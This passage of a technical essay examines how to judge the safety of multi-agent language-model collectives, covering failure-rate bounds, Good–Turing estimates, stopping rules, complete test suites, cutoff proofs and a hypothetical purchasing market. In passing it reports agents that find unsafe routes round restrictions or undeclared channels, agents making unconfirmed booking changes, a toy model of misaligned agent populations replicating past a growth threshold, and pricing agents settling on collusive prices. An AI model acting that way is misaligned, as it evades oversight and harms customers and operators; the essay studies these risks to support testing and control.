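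### Ten runs of 100 agents are ten samples

The rule of three assumes independent samples, but agents in the same run read one another's messages, draw on the same resources and face the same scenario. Ten runs with 100 agents each produce 1,000 agent histories, and setting *n* to 1,000 would violate that assumption.

Suppose a false message appears in 20% of a collective's runs and makes all 100 agents fail. The chance that it appears in none of ten runs is 11% (0.8¹⁰). A tester who counted agents would then report 1,000 successes and a failure probability below 0.3%, when the true figure for each agent is 20%. If the agents had been independent, a 20% failure rate would almost certainly have produced at least one failure among 1,000. Counting runs instead (*n* = 10) gives an upper limit of 26%, which is above the true 20%. The approximation 3/*n* gives 30%, but it is rough for so few runs.

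Counting agents also misdescribes emergent failures such as the meeting with two different times, where the run as a whole has failed, once.

Runs can also depend on one another. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) distinguishes tests whose results vary by chance from tests whose results depend on what earlier tests left behind. Statistics can handle chance variation as long as every result comes from the same distribution. Dependence on earlier tests is like entering 1 + 1 twice on a pocket calculator without clearing it, which produces 1 + 11 + 1. Böhme's remedy is to restore the entire environment to the same state before every test. For a collective, this means resetting the agents' memories, their shared files and any message board they use.

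### Testing as the discovery of species

The rule of three uses only the verdict on each run. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) uses more of the information in the logs by adapting a method from ecology, with each run treated as a captured animal and its behaviour as the species. Like the species formula that Bhardwaj borrows for agents' paths, the method treats what has turned up only once as a clue to what is still missing.

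The Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime codebreaking, turns this into a number. If *f*₁ behaviours occurred in exactly one of *n* runs, the probability that the next run shows something new is about

*f*₁ / *n*.

If we take one run out of the record, its behaviour is missing from the remaining runs only if it occurred exactly once. Repeating this for every run shows that a share *f*₁/*n* of the runs had a behaviour not seen in any other run. The next run will be compared with almost the same number of runs, so its chance of showing a new behaviour is about *f*₁/*n*.

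Böhme gives the example of testing an image-processing library for a week with AFL, a program that generates inputs automatically. A behaviour here is the path an input takes through the code and whether it caused a crash.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
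| Estimated share of reachable paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The time since the last discovery is a poor guide to whether to keep testing because it varies so much. After 24 hours, the most recent new path had appeared only 31 seconds earlier, which might have persuaded a tester to continue, but the estimated wait for the next one was about 15 minutes.

The estimated chance that the next run shows a new behaviour depends on how the tester labels behaviours, just as coverage depends on the choice of cells. Suppose a tester labels 1,000 runs of a collective by the sequence of agents that handled the task, and 12 sequences occur exactly once. The estimate is 12/1,000 = 1.2%, so about one further run in 83 should show a new sequence. Suppose the tester then relabels the same logs to include which tools each agent called and in what order, and 300 behaviours now occur exactly once. The estimate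 rises to 30%. If the labels are so detailed that no two runs share one, it is 100%.

When one run can show several behaviours, such as several interaction motifs, the formula estimates the average number of new behaviours in the next run, which can exceed 1. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) instead count the runs that contain at least one behaviour seen in no other run. If all 12 unique behaviours came from three unusual runs, the chance that the next run shows anything new is about 3/1,000 = 0.3%, not 1.2%.

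When Lee and Böhme tested the database program SQLite with random inputs, the chance of reaching new code fell below one in 1,000 after about 6 minutes. Their estimate of that chance fell below the same level after 7 minutes, but the ordinary Good–Turing estimate took almost 6 hours.

Another weakness of ecologists' formulas for the total number of species is that the estimate can depend on the sampling unit. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, set out a plan to check 12 such formulas for this problem on 32 real programs. They would divide the same test campaign into units of, say, 15 minutes and then 60 minutes. If a formula's estimate of the amount of reachable code changes much, the formula is probably unreliable. Anyone who estimates how many behaviours a collective has could make the same check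 by comparing the estimate from single runs with the estimate from runs grouped in tens.

### What new behaviour implies about failures

Böhme uses the probability of seeing new behaviour as an upper limit on the probability of a failure. The limit holds if every label includes whether the run passed or failed and no run has failed yet, because any failure would then be a new behaviour.

This holds for both fine and coarse labels, so the rise from 1.2% to 30% means only that the finer description gives a weaker limit, not that failures have become more likely. The 1,000 clean runs already limit the failure probability to 0.3% by the rule of three, which does not depend on the labels.

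Very coarse labels lead to the opposite mistake. If the only labels are "passed" and "failed", 1,000 clean runs all show the same behaviour. No behaviour appears exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of something new is zero. Yet a collective that fails in 0.3% of runs would produce this record one time in twenty. A tester who wants an upper limit on the failure rate should use the rule of three, which allows for failures missed by chance, because Good–Turing gives only a best guess.

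New behaviour is usually harmless, so the chance of seeing it can be much higher than the chance of a failure. Lee and Böhme checked this on four programs with known crashes. Even their improved estimate was off by 38 to 348 times the actual probability of finding a crash, and the ordinary Good–Turing estimate was off by 124 to 3,557 times.

The Good–Turing estimate is more useful when the oracle is weak. Both methods cover only failures that the oracle recognises, as Böhme notes for Good–Turing. In the meeting experiment, an oracle that read one calendar at a time would have passed the runs with two different meeting times. The tester could instead have a person examine one run of each observed behaviour. The estimate then gives the approximate chance that the next run shows a behaviour this person has not seen. This is reassuring only if runs with the same label are equally good, and a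 label such as "everyone has a meeting" would hide the conflicting meeting times. Finer labels reduce this danger, but they require the person to examine more runs and they raise the estimate.

### Tests that adapt to earlier results

Many tools that search for failures in collectives base new runs on earlier ones, so the chance of finding something new changes during testing. An estimate that pools all the runs then mixes different probabilities. If the first 900 runs contributed two behaviours seen only once, and the last 100 contributed ten because the search had reached unfamiliar situations, the pooled estimate is 1.2%, while the last 100 runs alone give an estimate of 10%.

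Böhme's 2018 evaluation found the estimates reasonably accurate even for AFL, which adapts in this way. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimates are systematically and substantially too low for adaptive testing, because the probability of discovering a given error rises as the search proceeds. A tester who trusts them may stop a campaign that should run orders of magnitude longer.

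The available corrections are crude. In Lee and Böhme's experiments with adaptive testing, one corrected estimate was at least 100 times too low for all eight programs. Their own corrected estimate was about 30 times too high on average. An estimate that is too high wastes testing time, but that is a much smaller problem than a false assurance of safety.

The rule of three has the same difficulty with adaptive tests. A thousand clean runs from an adaptive tool that searches for failures may be better evidence than a thousand ordinary runs, but nobody can convert them into a failure probability for ordinary use. A simple solution is for the tester to run the adaptive search first and the developer to repair the faults it finds. The tester then draws a fresh random sample of scenarios and uses only those runs for the estimate.

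### A rule for when to stop

The simplest stopping rules look only at the rate of discovery. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, mention a policy of stopping when a tool covers fewer than, say, ten new branches in 15 minutes. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, proposed a fuller rule in August 2026 for testing the software that plans a driverless car's route. The car drives in a simulator whose other traffic reacts to it. Testing may stop when all of the following hold:

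- Over a recent window of runs, coverage has grown by less than a chosen amount.
- The same window contains fewer new kinds of failure than a chosen number.
- The uncertainty interval around the estimated failure probability is narrower than a chosen width.
- The share of runs spoiled by the simulator is low, and no required condition remains untested.

Traffic generated by the simulator can produce false failures. For example, a car may brake sharply because the map has a gap in the road, which is not evidence of a fault in the planner. WM-Cov therefore counts only plausible runs towards coverage and failures, and counts repeated failures of the same kind once.

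Cui and colleagues tried the rule on a pool of run records they had built to contain genuine failures, duplicates and simulator errors. WM-Cov stopped after 66 runs and admitted no simulator errors. A method that aimed only for coverage needed 109 runs and admitted some simulator errors, but reached higher coverage. A method that looked only for risky runs stopped early but covered little.

The stopping rule they describe for this experiment leaves out the width of the failure estimate. The experiment therefore shows that filtering out bad runs can save effort, but not whether the complete rule stops testing at a sensible time. With 66 runs, the width could easily have been the condition that delayed stopping. Even if none of the runs had failed, the rule of three would still put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 4.5%.

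A narrow interval would not show that the collective is safe either, since the failure probability could lie between 49% and 51%. The interval also has to describe the right probability. WM-Cov selects risky runs more readily than others, so the share of failures among the selected runs mostly reflects the selection. From one pool of simulator events, it selected 99 genuine failures in 100, while random selection found 15.

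The condition on new kinds of failure depends on deciding which failures are duplicates. An audit of 141 records identified simulator errors perfectly, but exact agreement on the labels was only 41%, mainly because of disputes about duplicates.

In a separate experiment with a real simulator, Cui and colleagues requested 360 drives and got 304 complete runs and 56 partial ones. Of the 180 drives meant to last 5 seconds, 174 were complete, compared with 130 of the 180 meant to last 7.5 seconds. In one group of longer drives, the planner never responded. A tester who counted requests would have recorded these as drives without an accident.

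However, leaving out incomplete runs is not always right when testing a collective. In the meeting experiment, some runs went on indefinitely without agreement, and those were failures. Before testing, the tester has to decide which kinds of incomplete runs to attribute to the test environment and which to the agents.

Cui and colleagues state that their evidence does not establish a universal number of runs or show that a system is safe enough. Their rule is best understood as a way to notice when more runs of the same kind are no longer informative.

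### When real use differs from the tests

All of these methods support conclusions about failures in real use only if the test runs are drawn from the operational distribution, which is how often each scenario occurs in real use. Littlewood and Strigini require this for any prediction from test results. They note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment to another.

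The rule of three can give a limit that is too low when test conditions differ even moderately from real use. Imagine a collective that fails in 10% of runs when many requests arrive at once, and never otherwise. If busy periods make up 1% of the test runs, a test run fails with a probability of 0.1%, and 1,000 runs have a 37% chance of showing no failures. The rule would then give a limit of 300 failures in 100,000 runs. If busy periods make up 20% of real use, the collective will fail about 2,000 times in 100,000 runs, over six times that limit. The number of agents also has to match, so 1,000 runs without a failure with ten agents give no limit for twenty, unless a proof covers every population size.

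A tester who knows the real frequencies can correct for such a mismatch by sampling scenarios in those proportions. The problem is harder when agents adapt to one another, because the frequencies then change.

Agents may, for instance, keep shared notes from one task to the next. Resetting the notes before every run makes the runs independent, but every run then tests a collective on its first task. If the notes become misleading only after 50 tasks, 1,000 clean runs with resets provide no evidence about this problem. The tester can instead let the agents work through 50 tasks in a row before each reset. Each sequence then counts as one sample, because its tasks depend on one another. The same 1,000 tasks yield only 20 samples, and if none contains a failure, the upper limit on the probability that a sequence contains one is about 14%.

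Butler and Finelli's calculation assumes a constant failure probability. They note that a changing probability would require even more testing, because the tester would have to estimate it separately for each point in time.

Releasing a collective can also change how others behave towards it. Suppose its agents deal with urgent requests first, and 5% of requests in the old logs are marked urgent. Once other people's agents have learned that the mark gets a faster answer, they may put it on nearly everything. A sample from the old logs would then miss the conditions that the release created, even if it represented the past correctly. Cui and colleagues similarly point out that when simulated traffic reacts to the car, a different planner will meet different situations, so the tester has to generate new runs for it. In a collective, every agent is part of the other agents' environment, so replacing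 one can change the scenario for all of them.

The tester can keep counting runs after release, when they come from real use. But the rule of three applies only to a period in which the agents' behaviour stayed much the same. If the population changes noticeably every 1,000 runs, the tester never has more than 1,000 comparable runs, and the upper limit on the failure rate stays at 0.3% or higher however many years the collective operates.

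## Can a finite set of checks be proved sufficient for any number of agents?

Test runs without failures can only put an upper bound on the probability of failure, and only for the number of agents tested. For some systems, researchers have proved that passing a certain finite list of checks rules out a whole class of faults, in some cases for any number of agents. Agents built on language models satisfy few of the premises of these theorems unless developers restrict what the agents can do.

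### A complete test suite for a finite-state machine

A finite-state machine is always in one of a finite number of states, and its current state and the next input alone determine its output and its next state. One example is a gate in front of an airline's booking system, similar to one that Sikaroudi (2026) built in *Concordat* for a customer-service agent. The gate starts closed and accepts three inputs:

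- *yes*: the customer's message contains an explicit yes, and the gate opens or stays open.
- *other*: the customer writes anything else, and the gate closes or stays closed.
- *change*: the agent asks to change a booking. An open gate lets the request through and a closed gate blocks it. The gate's state stays the same.

With two states and three inputs, the gate has six transitions. The single test *change, other, yes, change, yes, other* exercises all six, so transition coverage is 100%. Suppose a fault leaves the gate open after the final *other*. The test still passes because it ends before the wrong state has any effect. In real use, a customer could say yes, then object, and have the booking changed anyway.

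Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, showed how to build a suite without such gaps. Testers now call his procedure the W-method. Each test first leads the machine through a transition and then applies inputs whose outputs reveal which state it has reached. For the gate, *change* is enough to tell the two states apart. If the gate under test has at most two states, five tests suffice:

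- *other, change*
- *change, change*
- *yes, yes, change*
- *yes, other, change*
- *yes, change, change*

The fourth test catches the fault. In this small case, we can prove that a gate that passes all five tests will respond correctly to every sequence of inputs, however long. Such a gate has blocked a request at the start and let one through after a *yes*, so it has two states that respond differently and, by assumption, no others. Its response to *change* therefore always shows which state it is in. The tests follow every transition and then use that response to check the resulting state.

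The guarantee requires all of the following:

- Only the current state and the input influence what happens next. There is no hidden counter and no randomness.
- The specification covers every input in every state, and the system under test accepts the same inputs.
- Every state in the specification is reachable, and no two of them behave alike.
- Every test starts from the same initial state.
- The tester knows an upper limit on the number of states in the system under test.

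Chow left the last of these to human judgement. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, explain why some such assumption is unavoidable. If the longest test in a suite has 100 inputs, a system can behave correctly for 100 inputs and go wrong on the next. They also consider a low limit unrealistic, because each additional yes/no variable in a program can double its number of states. For the gate, every extra state that the tester allows for triples the number of tests:

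| Hidden yes/no variables | Possible states | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 45 |
| 2 | 8 | 3,645 |
| 3 | 16 | 23,914,845 |
| 4 | 32 | about 10¹⁵ |

Vaandrager and Melse proved that W-method suites catch more than this table suggests, provided the extra states are easy to reach. The 15-test suite that allows for one extra state also catches every faulty gate with up to seven states, as long as each state is at most one input away from the initial state or from the state after a *yes*. But a gate that opens after three objections in a row can pass all 15 tests, because none of them contains that sequence.

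Test suites for small designs can be manageable. Chow worked through three designs by hand. A process-control module with five states and four inputs needed 48 test sequences, which revealed a subtle error that a suite covering every branch could have missed.

### From a few agents to any number

The W-method applies to one machine with a limited number of states, but the number of agents in a collective may not be fixed. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) solved this problem for one class of systems in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*. They used model checking, in which a program examines every reachable state of a model. Their example has 201 states with two robots and more than 10²⁷ with 30. With 90 robots, the model checker did not finish within an hour. Even a much faster computer could not check every possible number of robots one by one.

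In this class of systems, all agents are copies of one template. The template lists a finite number of local states, the actions an agent may take in each, and the state each action leads to. An individual action changes only the agent that takes it. All agents take a joint action together, and only when every agent is ready for it.

The properties to check are statements about every possible course of events, such as "agent *i* always stays in this region". They can also refer to what an agent knows, meaning what is true in every situation the agent cannot distinguish from the present one. The logic cannot express "in the next step", because such statements could be used to count the agents, which would make the problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could solve every case.

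A cutoff is a number of agents at which checking can stop, because a property that holds for every collective up to that size provably holds for all larger ones. Kouvaros and Lomuscio proved that, for the class of systems they study, the cutoff is the number of different agents the property refers to. A property that refers to *k* agents therefore holds for every collective of *k* or more if and only if it holds for *k*.

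The proof compares *k* agents on their own with the same *k* agents in a larger collective. The individual actions of the additional agents do not affect the *k* agents, so the larger collective can't make them do anything new. It also can't prevent anything they could do before, because each additional agent can copy one of the *k* and so never blocks a joint action. The agents are identical, so the checker can pick any *k* of them.

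In the robot example, each robot moves along its own track from position 0, and its sensor may be wrong by one position in either direction. It should stop in the goal region, which consists of positions 2 to 4. Its rule is to stop as soon as the sensor reads 3 or more. This is safe for one robot, because the sensor cannot read 3 before position 2 and cannot read less than 3 at position 4. The checker confirmed this and also examined what the robots know about each other:

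| Property | Cutoff | Result for any number of robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot that enters the goal region never leaves it | 1 | True |
| A robot never stops at position 0 or 1 | 1 | True |
| A robot that has stopped knows that every other robot is in the goal region | 2 | True |
| A robot that has stopped knows that every other robot has stopped | 2 | False |

The third property holds because the robots advance in step. Checking it with two robots took less than a tenth of a second and proved it for any number of robots. The fourth property fails because at position 2 one robot's sensor may read 3 while another's reads 1.

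The model checker examined every possible sequence of events in the two-robot model. Testing is weaker evidence, because after 1,000 runs with two real robots and no failures, the failure probability could still be as high as 0.3%, and the runs would not support any claim about three robots. However, the proof applies only to the model. If a real sensor can be wrong by two positions, a robot may stop at position 1, and the theorem does not rule this out.

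### Agents that get in each other's way

Kouvaros and Lomuscio note that the problem is undecidable for arbitrary agents and properties. They make it solvable by considering only systems whose agents interact very little. In these systems, for example, no rule can ensure that only one agent edits a file at a time, because if one agent can reach the editing state, a second can copy each of its steps and reach it too. A lock requires the first agent's action to prevent the second agent's, and these systems have no such actions.

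*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) allows several templates and a shared environment that can deal with one agent at a time, as a lock does. Its method needs no cutoff. It starts from an unsafe situation, such as two agents editing the same file, and works backwards to the situations that could lead to it. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula about numbers or other data can be true, lets the method treat situations with any number of agents together. If the search runs out of new situations without reaching a possible starting point, the unsafe situation can never occur, whatever the number of agents. The search may never end, but the paper gives a condition on the agents' rules that guarantees it will.

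Other systems have no cutoff, even for basic properties, as Horn and Sangnier (2020) point out in *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks*. They study agents that meet in pairs, with each meeting changing the state of both, and ask whether all the agents can reach a final state once the group is large enough. For identical agents, it is enough to find a number *n* such that groups of *n* and *n* + 1 can both finish. Any group of *n*² or more can then finish too, because it can split into groups of these two sizes. If groups of three and four can finish, 11 agents can divide into one group of three and two of four.

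*Finding Cut-offs in Leaderless Rendez-vous Protocols is Easy* (Balasubramanian, Esparza and Raskin, 2020) proves that an algorithm can decide fairly quickly (in polynomial time) whether such a group has a cutoff. Adding a single leader with its own program makes the problem enormously harder. The splitting argument then fails because one leader cannot belong to several groups. Many agent collectives have a coordinator of this kind. Even without a leader, the result shows only that all the agents can finish, whereas a tester would like to know that they always will.

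### Which premises hold for language-model agents

The premise that each agent has a small number of local states clearly fails. An agent's state includes the text in its context, which a language model reads as tokens, or word fragments. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a context of only 1,000 tokens can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ values. Peleska (2008) notes that hardware limits make every system finite-state, but with far too many states for equivalence testing in practice. Merging similar texts into a few abstract states would help only if every text in a group allowed the same behaviour, and nobody can show this for a language model.

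No one has the agent's template either. A developer may have the model's weights but cannot turn them into a table of states and transitions. If another company provides the model, that company may also replace it without the developer's consent.

Model checking and complete test suites can both allow for randomness. A template can allow several actions in the same state, and the model checker then examines all of them. A cautious developer can therefore assume that the language model may choose any available action, but then cannot prove properties that depend on it choosing sensibly. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) extends the W-method to non-deterministic automata, in which the same input can lead to different states. But the tester then has to find out which responses are possible, and a single run shows only one.

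The premise that agents come in one or a few kinds is easier to satisfy. Agents with the same model, prompt and tools can share a template even if they have read different things, because what they have read is part of their state. A developer who deploys all the agents can limit them to a few kinds, but nobody can do this in an open population.

The assumption that agents interact by fixed rules fails in two ways. Agents usually exchange free text, and nobody can list in advance how it will affect the recipient. They may also find channels that the developer did not declare. For example, a model that left out the message board in the OpenAI incident could have yielded a valid proof that the agents there could not coordinate.

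Formal verification of older kinds of multi-agent system is well established, but according to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), nobody had yet used it to check whether language-model agents keep to a negotiation protocol. The paper's software checks individual messages while the agents negotiate. This is practical, but it proves nothing about messages not yet sent.

### What a restricted protocol makes provable

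Developers can make some of the missing premises true by placing a small finite-state program, such as Sikaroudi's gate, between the language model and its tools. The template then describes the gate, and the model can choose any action the gate permits. If every agent in a collective has its own copy of the gate, the property "no agent changes a booking while its gate is closed" concerns each agent separately. Checking one gate therefore proves the property for any number of agents, provided they have no other way to change bookings.

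Sikaroudi tested the idea with single agents on 50 airline tasks. The simulated customers at first refused to confirm a change and told the agent to "just do it". A standard agent, which had the confirmation rule only in its prompt, made unconfirmed changes in 13 of 50 tasks with GPT-4.1 and in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5. The agent behind the gate made none. With GPT-4.1, the gated agent completed 22 tasks and the standard agent completed 20. With Haiku, the gated agent completed 105 runs and the standard agent completed 112. Both differences in completion could easily be due to chance.

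The zero is true by construction, as Sikaroudi acknowledges, because the gate and the measurement use the same test for a yes. The test looks for the words "yes", "yep" and "yeah", so "yes, but not that one" would open the gate. A proof about the gate guarantees that one of these words came before the change, but not that the customer agreed to it. The experiment does show that ordinary tests can miss the violations the gate prevents. In the first series of runs with Haiku, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still received full marks because the final booking was correct.

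Developers can also restrict the order of messages between agents. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) created a language for writing a whole workflow as one program. Their software then derives a separate program for each agent. One agent makes the decision at each choice or loop, and the software adds messages that tell the others what it decided. In one example, a planner may send a plan to a reviewer before an executor carries it out, and an orchestrator collects the results. Without the extra messages, the orchestrator might accept the executor's result before the reviewer's comments arrive, and the workflow could get stuck.

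Bollig and colleagues proved that workflows in this language never deadlock, meaning that the agents never all end up waiting for messages that will not come. A computer has checked the proof. The proof assumes only that each call to a language model returns a value of the right type, so it holds whatever the model writes. It also holds for workflows of any size, including those that a language model writes while the system is running. But each workflow names a fixed set of agents, so the theorem does not cover agents that join without being named in it.

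Deadlock-freedom is also a weak guarantee. Suppose a developer wrote the meeting experiment of Chugh and colleagues as such a workflow, with a loop that continues until the professor's agent declares an agreement. Every message would arrive, but the agents could still negotiate forever or stop with two different times in their calendars. To rule out conflicting times, the developer would have to take the decision away from the models, for example by having an ordinary program book the same time for everyone.

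*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues that covers 38 studies, describes two further difficulties. First, somebody has to state the property formally. When language models translated requirements into a formal planning language, only 25% to 34% of the translations on one benchmark had the right meaning, and a proof of a mistranslated requirement doesn't show that the system meets the original one. Second, agents may look for a way round a restriction. One system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues stress that this finding comes from a single study.

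### When a larger population crosses a threshold

A cutoff exists only if agents beyond a certain number do not affect the property being checked. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) describe a case in which the number of agents matters. A population of misaligned agents, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, tries to add new members. Crawley and Tanaka present their theory as a toy model, not as a source of precise predictions.

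In each period, the *N* agents make one joint attempt, which succeeds with probability *p*(*N*). A success adds κ new agents for every existing one. Whether or not the attempt succeeds, the population loses a share μ of its members. The average change per period is therefore

*N* × (κ × *p*(*N*) − μ).

The population shrinks if *p*(*N*) is below the critical value μ/κ and grows if it is above. If agents work separately, each with the same chance of success, the size of the population does not affect whether it grows. If they divide the work and share what they find, *p*(*N*) rises with *N*, so a large population can grow even though a small one made of the same agents would die out.

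Crawley and Tanaka give an example in which the critical value is 20% and a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time. Each doubling of the population reduces the probability of failure by about 2.4%. Their formula gives the following values:

| Agents | Success rate | Population |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | Shrinks |
| 64 | 14.3% | Shrinks |
| 256 | 18.3% | Shrinks |
| 463 | about 20% | Threshold |
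| 512 | 20.3% | Grows |

A laboratory that tested 16, 64 and 256 agents would see the population shrink every time. It might notice that the success rate was rising, but telling 10.0% from 14.3% by the usual statistical standards takes about 920 attempts at each size.

The method of Kouvaros and Lomuscio would not find this threshold even with a perfect model of the agents, because their logic has no probabilities. A joint attempt can succeed with either 16 or 512 agents, so a checker that tests only whether success is possible would give the same result for both.

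The threshold depends on the model's assumptions. Crawley and Tanaka assume that a group's useful work grows in proportion to its size, that the agents never run short of anything they need, and that a larger population is no easier to detect. If detection became more likely as the population grew, the threshold could be higher or might not exist. They do not claim that any current population is near the threshold. They note that OpenAI's published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents, while the company has used about 10,000 at once on a mathematical problem.

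They recommend enlarging populations gradually in controlled environments, measuring *p*(*N*) at each size, and repeating the measurements for every new generation of models. A laboratory could use these measurements to forecast the success rate at the next size, but only by assuming the curve continues the same way.

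## What would an argument that testing was sufficient have to show?

A team that reports "we covered 95% of the items and no test failed" usually wants people to conclude that its collective is safe enough to use. That conclusion does not follow from the two facts alone. It needs at least five further premises:

- The list of items includes everything that matters.
- One test of an item shows how the collective behaves in all the other runs that the item stands for.
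- The oracle recognises harm that the collective causes as a whole, as well as mistakes by single agents.
- The test environment resembles real use.
- The agents in use are the same as the agents in the tests.

### A market with five purchasing agents

A hypothetical market shows how each premise can fail. Five food manufacturers each have an agent that buys cardboard, pallets and six other supplies on an online marketplace. The agents are the only buyers, they buy equal amounts, and there is enough for all of them. Sellers serve the highest offers first, and the marketplace publishes each day's average price. Each manufacturer has told its agent to make sure supplies never run out, so each agent offers 2% more than the previous day's average.

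Each company tests its own agent on last year's recorded prices. The agent buys its cardboard at 2% above the average price and stays within its spending limit, so it passes. But when all five agents trade in the same market, their own offers determine the average. It rises by 2% a day and doubles in 35 days, although demand has not changed and the agents have not sent each other any messages. Prices stop rising only when the agents reach their spending limits.

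The tests cover eight products in five situations: an ordinary day, a shortage, a late delivery, faulty goods and a cancelled order. With five agents, that makes 8 × 5 × 5 = 200 items. The companies have tested 190 of them without a failure, so coverage is 95%.

### Items that nobody listed

All 200 items concern one agent at a time. Suppose the marketplace adds an item for every group of two or more agents that might buy the same product on the same day. Five agents form 26 such groups, so eight products add 208 items. The same tests now cover 190 of 408 items, or 47%.

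Nobody can prove that such a list is complete, especially since agents may influence one another through undeclared channels. The companies can still give reasons to believe that it includes the main dangers, by asking people who did not build the agents to draw up a second list or by comparing theirs with records of past failures. However, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the August 2026 framework for agents deployed across organisations, notes that public databases mostly contain dramatic failures, because companies seldom report the subtle ones they discover internally.

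The framework also catalogues conditions that make failures between organisations more likely, and a tester could turn each into items. In one, many agents respond to the same signal at once, as the purchasing agents do to the published average. In another, two companies' agents attach different meanings to the same message field, such as "deadline". The catalogue is deliberately selective, so covering all of it would not make the list complete.

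It also matters which ten items were untested. If they were the hardest to set up, such as shortages of several products, the tests may have covered the easiest 95%.

### What a single run can stand for

Suppose the companies now let all five agents buy cardboard together for three days. The average price rises by 6%, which a tester could easily mistake for ordinary variation. The item "all five agents buy cardboard" counts as covered, but the testers still don't know what happens over a month.

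Like any cell, the item rests on the assumption that the situations it groups together are alike, which Alexander and colleagues call the uniformity hypothesis. There is a specific reason to doubt this assumption in the market, because each day's offers affect the next day's prices and the effect accumulates.

The outcome also depends on how many agents outbid the average and how many merely match it:

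| Agents that offer 2% more | Price rise after 3 days | Price rise after 35 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 15% |
| 3 | 4% | 52% |
| 5 | 6% | 100% |

An agent might outbid the average when told to "make sure supplies never run out" but match it when told to "keep us supplied". *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) suggests rewording the agents' prompts without changing the intent, to see whether the collective behaves differently. It also advises repeating each simulation from the same starting point, because results vary by chance, and adding agents gradually to look for tipping points. The guidance is for agents that a single organisation controls, but these checks make just as much sense for the market.

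Reid and colleagues warn against treating a lack of observed failures as evidence that none can occur. A rare failure can stay hidden through many simulations of normal conditions, so they recommend provoking it, for example by making a tool fail or adding a malfunctioning agent. In the market, testers could make one agent offer 10% too much for a single day. Even if the agents otherwise only matched the average, the price would stay 2% higher permanently, because nothing in their rule would bring it down.

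The 190 clean tests cannot make up for these gaps. The companies chose them from a list, so the tests do not support the upper bound of about 1.6% on the failure probability that a random sample of real use would give.

### Harm that every agent's own test misses

After 35 days, each agent has kept its company supplied, paid a price close to the market average and broken no rule. An oracle that checks only these three things would pass all five agents even in a joint test of the right length, so it also has to check the market price.

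Prices also rise together when raw materials become more expensive, so the oracle needs a baseline for comparison. Reid and colleagues recommend using a human team's performance, for example, or the best possible result where it can be calculated. In the market, testers could repeat the run with the same demand and costs but replace the agents with five simple programs that always offer the previous day's average price. The price would then stay flat, showing that the doubling came from the agents.

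The companies in this example lose money, so they have a reason to look for the problem. Companies whose agents sell can instead profit from a problem, which gives them a reason not to look for it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes sellers' agents that each learn that competitors match price cuts and often follow price rises. Prices settle above the competitive level without any agreement, and customers pay the difference. The framework cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms did not use language models, but researchers have also seen agents based on language models reach such prices in simulations.

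Sellers who profit from a failure are poor judges of whether it is a failure, so someone else has to run the oracle. Under the framework's proposal, the marketplace would watch for matching price moves across all participants and suspend the agents involved. Testers can check such an oracle by giving it a record in which the price of cardboard doubles while costs stay the same. If it raises no alarm, then its passing other records is weak evidence that they contain no failure.

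### A test market that reacts like the real one

Recorded prices are a poor test environment for purchasing agents because they do not react to the agents' offers. A company could build a simulated market instead, but it does not know how the other four companies' agents work. It could fill the simulation with copies of its own agent. If that agent only matches the average, the simulated price stays flat, even when the other companies' agents outbid the average and the real price rises by 74% in 35 days.

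*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises testing the whole system rather than its components, but notes that no single company can do this when the agents belong to several. It therefore recommends that the companies' agreement require joint tests in a shared environment. As a fallback, it suggests testing with simulated versions of other companies' agents, though these tests are less valid. Researchers are still developing methods for joint tests, and competitors may hesitate to enter agents that reveal how they bid.

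Reid and colleagues propose testing in stages, from simplified simulations to an isolated but realistic environment, then a limited pilot, and finally full use with monitoring. If the results of two stages disagree, testers should find out why before they continue. A pilot can mislead because people often supervise it more closely than they will the finished system. For example, an employee who has to approve every purchase may reject the offers that would have started the price rise.

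They also suggest a safety factor to allow for differences between simulation and reality. If 1% of simulated runs fail and the factor is five, the tester should expect about 5% to fail in use. This doesn't work when no test has failed, because five times zero is zero. The tester would then have to multiply an upper limit on the failure rate. If 300 runs drawn at random from the simulated conditions all succeed, that limit is 1%, and a factor of five raises it to 5%. The tester still has to use judgement to choose the factor.

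### Agents that change after the test

By the standard of Reid and colleagues, an agent with a reworded prompt or an additional tool is effectively a different agent. If each of the five companies changes its agent once every four weeks, the combination of agents in the market changes every five or six days on average. Nobody could then observe a 35-day price rise in real use with the same agents throughout.

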